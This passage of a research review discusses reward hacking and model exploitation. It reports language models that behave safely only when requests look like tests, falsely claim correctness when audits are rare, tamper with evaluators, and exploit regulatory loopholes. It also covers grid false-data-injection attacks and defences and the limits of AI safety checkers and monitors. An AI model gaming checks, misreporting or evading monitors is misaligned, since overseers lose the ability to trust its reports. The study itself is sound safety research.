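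In early runs, the agent found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent reached states unlike those in the recordings, and that the simulator's predictions were wrong in those states. The agent also had access to the simulator's internal state, which made its faults easier to exploit.

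They then varied the amount of randomness in the simulator's predictions, trained an agent at each setting, and tested it in the real game.

| Randomness setting | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so that agent didn't need to find a trick to score well. More randomness made the simulator's faults harder to exploit, but too much made the task too difficult to learn. Finding the best setting required tests in the real game, because the agent that scored highest in the simulator scored lowest in the real game.

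In the real game, the agents that had relied on the simulator's faults merely lost. A similar failure would cause harm only if someone let the agent act on real equipment and the failed action was harmful, such as overloading a power line.

Researchers now train robots with learned simulators, which generate video of what would happen if the robot carried out a given series of movements. These simulators often show a successful grasp when the real one would fail, an error that could let an unsafe robot pass a safety check. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted success rates with those measured in a conventional physics simulator, for four robot policies on three tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. The overall trend in the baseline predictions implies a success rate of about 9 per cent for a policy that always fails. An improved simulator reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage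 points. Because the comparison did not use physical robots, it does not show how well either learned simulator predicts their performance.

### Training that allows for model error

One remedy is to have the agent maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose the models predict an average reward of 10 for plan A but differ by 4, and predict an average of 8 for plan B but differ by 0.5. With a penalty of one point for each point of disagreement, A scores 6 and B scores 7.5, so the agent chooses B.

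MOReL, a 2020 method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues discuss, replaces highly uncertain outcomes with dead ends so that the agent learns to avoid them. There is a proven limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

A penalty based on disagreement works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Models trained on the same data may share a mistake, in which case they agree and the penalty misses it. Too much caution also limits what the system can learn. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes how hard it is to decide which simulated experience to train on. A strict threshold discards useful experience, and a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict.

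In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test a different approach that limits how far errors can build up. They start many of the simulated attempts near the decisive moment of a task, so that the simulator has fewer steps to predict. After a first round of training, they update the simulator with recordings of new attempts by the improved policy, because it reaches situations that the old recordings didn't cover.

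Tests on two physical robot arms covered three tasks per arm, with 30 attempts at each task. On the first arm, the original policy succeeded in 46 of 90 attempts. An earlier method of training in a learned simulator raised this to 58, and WoVR raised it to 72. On the second arm, the figures were 14, 17 and 26. The earlier method helped on the first arm, but its three extra successes on the second could easily be due to chance.

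WoVR did better on both arms, but it also used a more accurate simulator, so these trials do not show how much of the improvement came from limiting the build-up of errors. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its task but not whether its failures did any damage.

Their tests in a conventional simulator fit the theory that errors matter more over longer horizons. Starting from a weak policy, the earlier method improved success rates on all three groups of shorter tasks but left the rate on the longest tasks at 13.8 per cent. WoVR raised that rate to 35.8 per cent.

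*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that policies trained on a simulator's partly false predictions often still worked well on the real robot. Such training helps only if the false predictions do not dominate the policy changes that matter in real attempts. If they do, training can gradually teach the policy to exploit them. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same danger and proposes a training method that reduces the influence of false predictions.

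### Language models that find flaws without being told to look

An agent can also exploit a rule or score that fails to capture what its designers wanted, even if the model of the world is accurate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour and distinguishes these flawed objectives from flawed environments. In one flawed environment, agents playing hide-and-seek exploited errors in a physics simulator, for example by pushing a ramp through a solid wall.

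Another case in the collection involved real hardware. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The search found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but the circuit was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The scoring method examined only two milliseconds of output at a time, and a separate oscilloscope showed that the signal was unstable. Dharna and colleagues chose their accounts because the behaviour was surprising, so the collection shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

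Two studies from 2026 tested language models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In both studies, the models in training received no instructions to look for flaws.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate flaw:

- In the first game, the style of a request indicated whether it resembled a safety test. The models learned to respond safely to requests that looked like tests and unsafely to others.
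- In the second, the models graded their own answers, and only some of the grades were audited. When audits were rare, the models claimed to be right whether they were or not.
- The third game scored summaries by their overlap in wording with another text, and the models raised this score at the expense of quality.
- In the fourth, the models could interfere with the system that evaluated their work, and they learned to do so.

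Of the four games, the self-grading game is the closest to sending a checker a false report. Suppose a false claim earns 1 point if nobody checks it and loses 4 points if somebody does. On average, lying gains points if auditors check fewer than one claim in five. The model does not have to work this out. According to IBM Research, models in the first two games found the behaviour by chance, were rewarded, and then did it more often. Chance and reward are enough to explain how the behaviour began, without any plan to deceive, although IBM Research links the results to "AI scheming".

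IBM Research reports that the behaviour carried over to new tasks, and that models trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more often. It gives no rates and describes no comparison with games that lacked the flaw, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also presents the problem as one that can arise even if the reward is correct. The third game does not fit that description, because its reward is based on overlap in wording, which is a poor measure of a summary's quality. Under Dharna and colleagues' distinction, that game has a flawed objective.

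*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and finds that reinforcement learning is associated with a substantially higher rate of exploiting flaws. This is more direct evidence about the effect of training, but the models' training also differed in other ways.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) presents SocioHack, a test containing 72 simulated systems of rules in fields such as finance and healthcare. Thirty-two reproduce real regulations as they were before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain invented loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to fictional worlds.

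The language model in training receives the rules and the scoring system, and writes 60 plans for earning a high score under each set of rules. A second language model calculates what each plan would achieve, using instructions that the first model does not receive. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it.

The main measure is the share of later amendments that closed a loophole at least one plan had found. On the real regulations, the trained model scored 61.25 per cent. The same model without the extra training scored 53.75 per cent when it wrote all 60 plans in one batch. An evolutionary search scored 53.44 per cent, and repeated prompting with the growing list of rules scored 42.81 per cent.

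Training added 7.5 percentage points to what the model could already do when asked for a high score. On the invented loopholes, it gave no advantage over the best alternative. The trained model found 51.95 per cent, compared with 52.39 per cent for the evolutionary search. In the fictional worlds, it found 52.10 per cent, compared with 60.60 per cent for the untrained model. The model therefore had most of its ability to find loopholes before this training.

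The model may have read about the real loopholes, since they are public knowledge. Memory is a less likely explanation in the fictional worlds, where every method still found more than half of the loopholes. A model trained on the real regulations also scored more than 15 percentage points higher on the invented and fictional ones than models trained on those directly. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated it.

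In a third check, Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether the plans exploited the rules or only quirks of the simulator. They asked the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it could not reliably predict this, which suggests that the plans targeted the rules. Human reviewers also agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of 100 sampled decisions about whether a plan matched a real loophole.

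If the plans did target the rules, SocioHack is mainly evidence about incomplete rules rather than wrong predictions of an action's effects. The whole experiment took place in simulation, with no independent physical check. Liu, Mou and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage.

They also tried several ways to stop the behaviour. Making the penalties in the scoring system up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model found in total. They then tested standard methods for restraining training on three of the real regulations. The model found 70 per cent of the loopholes on average without these methods, and 57 per cent with the most effective one, which made its plans less varied. When the model reviewed its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes it had found.

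Refusals did not help much either. The model often refused when openly asked to find a loophole, but it almost never refused to write a plan for getting a high score, even when the plan relied on a loophole.

In five of the simulated systems, the researchers kept adding a rule after each exploit for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the model still found loopholes. Many of the new rules banned the visible behaviour without removing the incentive for it, and later plans often used the same method while complying with the wording of the new rule.

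## Tests of defences

In the SocioHack experiment, adding a rule after each exploit did not prevent the next one. Engineers who defend a state estimator have an advantage, because they know in advance, from a proof by Liu and colleagues, which false readings leave the residual unchanged. They can make some readings impossible to falsify, change the grid so that an attacker's H is out of date, or look for other signs that an accepted estimate is wrong. Researchers have tested these defences almost entirely in simulation.

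### Protected measurements

An operator can protect a reading by encrypting it on its way to the control centre or by installing tamper-proof equipment. Protecting every meter would be expensive, so the operator needs to know which readings are most exposed. Teixeira and colleagues, who fed false data to real control-centre software, measure this with a security metric, which they calculate from the linear model. A reading's metric is the smallest number of readings, including that one, that an attacker would have to falsify to change it without changing the residual.

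The three meters in the earlier example all measure the same quantity. Changing one reading unnoticed requires changing all three, so each meter has a metric of 3. Adding a fourth meter raises the metric to 4. If the operator instead secures one of the three, the metric for the other two becomes infinite, because the secured reading would contradict any false reading from them.

On the 27-bus network that came with the software, about a third of the readings had a metric of 3 or 4, another third had a metric between 6 and 10, and the rest had a metric above 20 or infinite. Infinite values are possible even without secured meters because the estimator treats some facts as certain, such as zero flow on a disconnected line. Teixeira and colleagues then recalculated the metric as if the operator had installed every possible meter. The values rose, meaning undetectable changes became harder, but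 the finite ones stayed finite, so those changes were still possible.

The metric can also make a grid look safer than it is. A single device usually collects all the readings in a substation, so an attacker who controls that device controls several readings at once.

Bobba and colleagues worked out how many readings an operator has to secure in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010). In the linear model, it is necessary and sufficient to secure a basic set of measurements, which means n readings that would determine all n state variables on their own. To see why, let Hₛ be the rows of H that belong to the secured readings. An undetectable error Hc has to leave those readings unchanged, so

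Hₛc = 0

If the secured readings determine the state, the only solution is c = 0, which means no error. Otherwise, a nonzero c also solves the equation, and an attacker who controls all the remaining meters could introduce that error unnoticed.

MISO's model has 54,433 buses, one of which is the reference for the voltage angles, so a basic set for the linear version needs 54,432 independent secured readings. Facts that the estimator treats as certain count towards this total, which reduces the number of meters to protect.

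In *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe ways to spend a limited protection budget, such as raising either the lowest or the average metric on the grid. They note that encryption takes computing power and delays the data, which may make it impractical on a large grid. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly and time-stamp them by satellite, can provide independent readings, but they are expensive to install widely, and false satellite signals can corrupt their time stamps.

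Even a fully secured basic set does not guarantee a correct estimate. Suppose one of the three meters is secured and reads the true value, 100, while the other two read too high by the same amount. Ignoring ordinary noise, J reaches its threshold of 5.99 only when those two are about 3 standard deviations too high, and by then the estimate is off by 2. When the alarm sounds, the usual procedure would delete the correct reading, as in the earlier example, unless the software is told which readings to trust. Securing a meter against tampering also does not correct bad calibration.

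### Moving target defence

Moving target defence changes the physical properties of the grid, usually the reactance of some lines, so that an attacker's knowledge of H goes out of date. Operators can make the change remotely through devices attached to the lines, which are normally used to control power flows. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as cheap to install where a grid already has these devices.

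Three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines show how it works. In the linear model, the flows obey

P₁₂ + P₂₃ = P₁₃

where P₁₂ is the flow from bus 1 to bus 2, and so on. If the operator halves the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2, the rule becomes

½P₁₂ + P₂₃ = P₁₃

A falsification that adds 10 megawatts to both P₁₂ and P₁₃ satisfies the old rule but violates the new one by 5 megawatts, so it now leaves a residual. A falsification that doesn't involve the altered line may still satisfy the new rule, so the defence only covers errors that the change affects.

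This differs from the secret test signals discussed earlier, which leave the system's equations as they were.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues call the defence complete if it makes all false data built on the old H detectable. This requires at least twice as many branches (lines and transformers) as state variables, which few real grids have. The simulated Texas grid, whose state variables are 1,999 voltage angles, would need 3,998 branches but has 3,210. Even a complete defence can miss false data, because noise can hide a small residual. A false reading that is detectable in principle may set off the alarm only slightly more often than a genuine one.

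The defence also costs money every hour it runs. Operators normally set the lines to keep the cost of generation or the losses low, and departing from those settings raises that cost or those losses. One study cited in the survey estimates that changing the settings every few hours is frequent enough to keep an attacker's knowledge out of date.

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, measured the trade-off between detection and cost on a simulated 14-bus network. The false data were designed to fool both a neural network and the residual test. A large change in reactance exposed more than 99 per cent of them but raised generation costs by 1.6 per cent. A smaller change exposed only 9 per cent. Combining the smaller change with a group of neural networks, retrained after each change, again exposed more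 than 99 per cent and raised costs by only 0.1 per cent.

The choice of lines matters as well as the size of the change. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) compares several ways of choosing them on simulated grids where about 20 per cent of the branches have adjustable devices. The paper's own method trains a generative model on good solutions and uses it to propose several alternatives for each operating condition. The residual test had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent throughout.

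| How the changes are chosen | Detected, 118 buses | Added cost per hour | Detected, 300 buses | Added cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing detection against cost | 95.7% | $5,300 | 94.1% | $18,600 |
| Preparing for the worst attack direction | 93.8% | $8,900 | 92.4% | $29,700 |
| Maximizing a statistical difference | 93.2% | $15,700 | 90.8% | $45,200 |
| Xiao and Weng's generative model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 97.3% | $5,400 |

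In this comparison, the methods that needed more computation detected less. The new method has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because it learned from 100 solutions for each training condition, all produced by the method in the first row, with more weight on the better ones. The older method searches for a single solution to each test problem and can stop at a mediocre one. Repeating that search and keeping the best result might narrow the gap, but each run took about 20 seconds on the smaller grid, compared with 0.6 seconds for a proposal from the new model.

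Even the cheapest method would cost about $15 million a year on the smaller grid if it ran continuously. Between 6 and 8 per cent of its proposals left the simulation without a power-flow solution, so an operator would have to screen the proposals first. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for a control room, since one estimate a minute would produce 72 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but catch fewer attacks.

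The table's detection rates are for attackers who rely on outdated knowledge of the grid. Attackers who adapt to the defence can weaken it, but in Xiao and Weng's tests detection fell more slowly when the operator chose at random among several good changes.

Having several options also helps when some devices are busy controlling power flows. When about 20 per cent of the devices were unavailable, Xiao and Weng's method still had a usable option in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 25 per cent for the method in the first row.

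When Lakshminarayana and colleagues published their survey, they knew of no real-world demonstration that deliberate reactance changes are practical. Researchers had also paid little attention to wear on the devices, brief disturbances in voltage and frequency, or the views of grid operators.

### Learned detectors

Other researchers train software on recorded or simulated readings to judge whether new ones look genuine. By 2020 this was a large field, and Sayghe and colleagues found that such detectors generally did better than the residual test. But most experiments used randomly generated false data, and nearly all were run in simulation. One of the first studies compared several learning methods but did not test them on false data that fit the grid model, which is the hardest kind to detect.

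The usual scores also make it hard to judge how well a detector would work in a control room. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of false readings and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of genuine ones. If half the readings in the test data are false, its F1 score is 0.92 out of 1. If only one reading in 10,000 is false, the score drops below 0.01, because nearly every alarm is a mistake.

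Chen and colleagues' experiments show that a detector can fail when false data differ from those it has learned to recognise. They tested four neural-network defences that stay fixed after training, on simulated power grids of 14, 30 and 118 buses. These defences correctly classified between 89.5 and 98.9 per cent of genuine readings and ordinary false data, but detected none of the false data from an attacker who kept adapting to them. Defences that varied or combined several networks caught between 72 and 92 per cent of such an attacker's false data. The full combination with moving target defence caught more than 99 per cent on all three grids. It also correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the genuine readings and ordinary false data, but this figure is not a false-alarm rate because it covers both kinds of data.

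All these data came from a simulator. Demand at each bus varied between 80 and 120 per cent of its normal level, and the generators always ran at the cheapest settings. Chen and colleagues expect similar results with real demand records. That may be optimistic, because the simulated genuine states cover a narrow range, which makes false ones easier to recognise. On a real grid, outages and operators' decisions also produce genuine but unusual states.

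In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for small falsifications of meter readings that greatly change the estimate of a grid's state. These are possible because some changes in the state hardly affect the readings. In one simulation, false data moved the estimated state by more than 5 per cent while the residual stayed close to zero.

Li and colleagues' detector infers from recent readings the relations that normally hold among the meters, then measures how far each new set of readings departs from them. Its main innovation is to scale the data by dividing every reading in a set by the same number, which preserves physical relations such as the triangle rule above. Many detectors instead divide each meter's readings by that meter's own typical variation, which distorts those relations.

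Li and colleagues tested the detector on networks of 14 to 118 buses, using demand records from a utility in Pittsburgh. The attack period stood out in its scores on every network. Four other learned detectors were less reliable. One failed on every network, two did well on the smallest but raised false alarms on larger ones, and the fourth did better on larger networks but missed the attack on the smallest. With the AC model, the new detector's scores fluctuated more, but the attack was still visible. They report F1 scores but no numerical false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the detector would interrupt an operator with false alarms.

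The detector worked only up to a noise level of about 0.01 in standardised units, a level typical of phasor measurement units. Above that, neither it nor the other detectors could reliably distinguish attacks from normal variation. On the 14-bus network, false data could shift the estimated state by 5 per cent undetected at noise levels of about 0.08 or more.

### Checks on demand

Attacks on dispatch shift apparent demand, so the detector that Chu and colleagues added to their 2021 software platform examines the estimated demand instead of the residual. It compares the present demand at each bus with past records, finds the most similar case, and raises an alarm if even that case is too different.

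The detector checks small groups of neighbouring loads separately because a local change on a large grid could be hard to detect when all the loads are compared at once. Suppose each of the 1,125 loads on the Texas grid differs by 1 megawatt from the closest past case. The total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is about 34. If false data add an unrelated change of 5 megawatts to each of 10 loads, the total distance rises only to about 37. In a group of 20 loads that includes those 10, the distance rises from about 4.5 to about 16.

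However, false alarms accumulate, because a single suspicious group sets off the alarm. If each of 100 independent groups has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the rate for the whole grid is almost 10 per cent.

In tests on the Texas grid, the detector caught almost every attack that would have caused a significant overload. Smaller attacks were harder to catch, and the detection rate depended on how many false alarms the operator would accept. The same research group designed the attacks and the detector, so an independent test would be useful.

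A second detector from the group predicts demand at each bus for the next time step. A learned classifier then labels the difference between forecast and estimate as a likely attack or normal variation. This is the closest the platform study comes to checking the grid's predicted condition, and it covers only demand. After an alarm, the forecasts could also replace suspect values so that dispatch could continue without the false data.

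Both methods need a history free of falsified data. They can also mistake a real change for an attack, for example when a large new customer connects to the grid. But they make it harder for an attacker to shift demand by a large amount, and the N-1 rule leaves a margin that can absorb many smaller shifts.

### What each defence adds

Suppose a set of readings, z, fits the checker's model perfectly and indicates the state x + c. Either the readings are genuine, or the grid is in state x and the readings contain an error of Hc. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence changes the odds between two explanations, gives

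P(false | z) / P(genuine | z) = [P(z | false) / P(z | genuine)] × [P(false) / P(genuine)]

The left side is the odds that the readings are false after the checker has seen them, and the last ratio is the odds beforehand. The middle ratio compares how probable the readings are under the two explanations. Here it equals 1 because the readings are equally probable under both, so the odds stay the same. No calculation that uses only z and H, whether a chi-square test or a neural network, can change them.

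A secured meter adds independent information. If the grid is in state x, the meter's reading would be very unlikely in state x + c, so the middle ratio is no longer 1. Moving target defence has the same effect because it alters the grid and leaves the attacker uncertain about H. False data built on the old H are unlikely to match the readings from any genuine state of the altered grid. The defence can also expose an accidental error, provided the error doesn't change along with the grid. But if an attacker learns the new H in time, the ratio returns to 1.

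Demand records and forecasts also provide independent information, but they change the odds before the readings are considered. Suppose a given falsification has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and past records suggest that the demand implied by the readings occurs once in 10,000 cases. The readings are then still about 100 times more likely to be genuine than to be a falsification of an ordinary state. If such demand occurs only once in a billion cases, they are about 1,000 times more likely to be false. Past records can therefore expose a false state only if it is implausible.

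A learned detector can belong in either group, depending on what it has learned. If it has learned only which readings are consistent with one another, it examines the same data more closely, as the residual test does. Li and colleagues' detector works this way, and according to their analysis it responds to the part of an error that violates the grid's physical relations. Detectors with memory can accumulate evidence of such violations over time, but an error that satisfies the relations exactly produces none. A detector that has learned which states are usual at a given hour or season adds outside information, even though that information originally came from the same meters.

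Reading the data more closely is still useful because it costs little and many errors don't fit perfectly. One design in the survey by Lakshminarayana and colleagues monitors continuously with a learned detector and changes the line reactances only after an alarm. Genuine readings should still fit after the change, while false ones probably won't. This reduces false alarms and operating costs, but a false reading that the detector misses never triggers the second test.

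## Whether the grid results apply to checks on AI agents

Better evidence about the present state of the world does not correct an error in the checker's model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a checker designed to remain reliable even though no model is exact.

The proposal puts a checker with three components between an AI system and the world, and no output takes effect without the checker's approval. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that an output meets the specification within the model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

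Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance because testers may miss serious failures. For example, they note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

The verifier checks only what the AI proposes, so nobody has to understand the AI's inner workings or goals. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) proves that if the verifier's judgements are correct, every action that takes effect is permissible, whatever program proposed it.

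### Why a sound model would be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every effect relevant to safety and, "if feasible", to over-approximate those effects. A sound over-approximation is a model whose possible outcomes include everything that can really happen and may also include things that cannot.

Suppose an agent proposes action a when the world is in state s. Let R(s, a) be the set of outcomes that can really follow, M(s, a) the set that the model allows, and S the set of safe outcomes. If the model is sound and the verifier has proved the action safe within it, then

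R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) ⊆ S

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Every real outcome is therefore safe. If an approved action does lead to an unsafe outcome, that outcome is in R but not in S. It can't be in M either, because everything in M is safe, so the model was not sound for that state and action.

This holds however hard the agent searches, since a search cannot find an error that doesn't exist. It is also consistent with the theorem on model exploitation, because a sound model may rank two policies in the wrong order without causing the verifier to approve a harmful action.

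For example, suppose an equipment room must not get hotter than 50 °C. It is now 40 °C, and a heater warms it by between 4 and 6 degrees an hour, depending on the weather. A model that always predicts 5 degrees an hour is right on average but not sound. With it, the verifier would approve two hours of heating, which could take the room to 52 °C. A model that allows for anything between 3 and 7 degrees an hour is sound. With that model, the verifier would approve at most 85 minutes, and the room would reach only 48.5 °C even in the worst weather.

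The proof also depends on the starting state. If the thermometer reads 40 °C when the room is really at 45 °C, 85 minutes of heating could take it to 53.5 °C, even though the model of the heater is sound. The checker can allow for thermometer errors of up to 2 degrees by assuming a starting temperature of 42 °C, which cuts the approved time to 68 minutes, but this doesn't protect against the 5-degree error. A guarantee about actions therefore requires a limit on how wrong the reports can be, and the grid research shows that a consistency check may not provide one.

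### What soundness costs

In the example, up to 100 minutes of heating would actually be safe, so the sound model rejects some useful actions. If the designers knew less about the heater and had to allow for 20 degrees an hour, the limit would fall to 30 minutes. A model that allowed for any temperature would be sound, but a verifier using it could never approve anything.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that when danger depends on what a computer program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. A finite list of banned programs doesn't solve the problem, because infinitely many programs do the same harm. The theorem covers all possible programs, so a checker can still block exactly the dangerous actions in a simple enough class, such as choosing how long to run a heater.

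Checking is also harder when people are part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest listing a range of possible behaviours instead and requiring the verifier to prove safety for each of them. The model is sound only if the range includes everything people might do, and few actions may pass with a range that wide.

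### Short horizons, monitors and fallback controllers

A model's range of possible outcomes usually widens the further ahead it predicts, and one way to limit this is to verify only a short period at a time. Supporters of the proposal recommend combining this with a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, not that the main controller will always be safe.

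In the heated room, the backup could be a switch that turns the heater off. Suppose the temperature stops rising as soon as the heater is off, and the checker reviews the reading every 10 minutes. Under the sound model, the room can warm by at most 1.17 degrees before the next review, so the heater may continue whenever the reading is below 48.83 °C. If the room is warming by 5 degrees an hour, the heater runs for 110 minutes instead of 85, and the temperature peaks at about 49.2 °C. The checker allows the longer run because at each review it replaces a cautious prediction with a new reading.

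This works only if a safe fallback exists. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. Switching off a power grid isn't a safe fallback either, because it would cause a blackout, one of the harms the checker is supposed to prevent.

They also give a simple formula for the effect of model error over time. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

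(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1 per cent, this is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. The formula holds only if ε is the error rate for the actions the agent chooses. If engineers estimate ε from ordinary operation, the error rate may be much higher for an agent that favours actions the model gets wrong.

The last safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup if they differ too much. This is essentially a residual test, so, like bad-data detection, it can't detect problems that leave the residual small. It also reacts only after the first wrong prediction, which is too late if a single action does irreversible damage.

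### What researchers have built

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In its original plan, ARIA promised a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, and a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Energy networks were among the intended applications.

ARIA's programme has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to develop. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also dropped its second phase of demonstrations on physical systems,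 although first-phase projects will run to completion. Ammann writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027.

The change makes a large demonstration on something like a power grid less likely. But cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can describe a program's code far more exactly than a physical system. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids and other infrastructure. It could help stop attackers from altering meter readings on their way to a control centre, but it would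 not correct a faulty meter or a wrong grid model.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a small physical test of a related design. The test used an indoor robot with a shield, a verified component that overrides unsafe movements. The shield uses laser distance readings, which are separate from the information the robot uses to plan its route. The robot completed its task in 11 of 18 runs both with and without the shield. It collided in five of the runs without the shield and in none with it.

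The shield therefore prevented collisions without making the robot less useful in this test. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a low collision rate on their own, since a robot that collides in 15 per cent of runs would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 18 without a collision. The proof is stronger evidence, but it applies only while the distance sensors are properly calibrated, which the proof itself cannot establish.

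### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

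In a 2025 reply to their critics, supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI accepted that any guarantee is relative to a model, but argued that the model needs only to be sound, not exact. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they can still be false. The engineers who simulated the 1996 blackout had an explicit model, and it predicted a stable grid.

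Dickson also objects that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in an entire human body for years. The supporters answer that a narrower question can be enough, such as whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. They accept that a rule based on this question would also reject some useful gene therapies. Over-approximation like this can make a problem manageable, but a proof that a virus cannot enter cells would not cover every way a DNA sequence could cause harm.

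Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions. The supporters reply that a sound model can use ranges instead of exact values, as the model of the heated room does. The grid research makes his objection more serious, because falsified readings can produce a range that doesn't include the real state.

Dickson also objects that AI will not help enough with modelling until it is already superintelligent. The supporters expect AI assistants to speed up the work much sooner, with people checking the models. Progress on verification has been rapid. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI's success rate at one verification task rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When AI had to write verified code, it succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. But Dickson had already accepted that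 AI would help with proofs. His objection is about modelling the physical world, which these figures do not measure.

Finally, Dickson asks how a user could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The supporters suggest cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but these methods also require that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues more broadly that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong, and also considers large AI models impossible to verify. The supporters reply that they want to verify an AI's outputs, not its internal workings.

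The supporters cite a table-tennis robot, trained entirely in simulation, as evidence that a useful model can leave out a lot. Its designers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. Its success shows that a simplified model can be accurate enough to play well, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. The supporters acknowledge that the model had no certified limit on its error.

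Hatfield-Dodds still rejected the claim that anyone could build models both sound and precise enough to be useful. He also objected that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when defending the proposal's feasibility, but about powerful general AI when defending its importance. He added that a runtime monitor would be pointless if a guarantee were real.

The complaint about monitors is weaker than the complaint about scope, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can test whether its conditions still hold. On scope, the supporters say their approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, and that many narrow applications could together make society safer. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it leaves open-ended AI agents without a guarantee.

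### What can now be measured

The dispute depends on whether anyone can show that a model is good enough for a particular use. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a learned world model in safety-critical use. Current benchmarks measure how realistic generated video looks, whether objects in it obey everyday physics, and how useful a model is for training and testing robots. A model that scores well on them can still fail in rare conditions.

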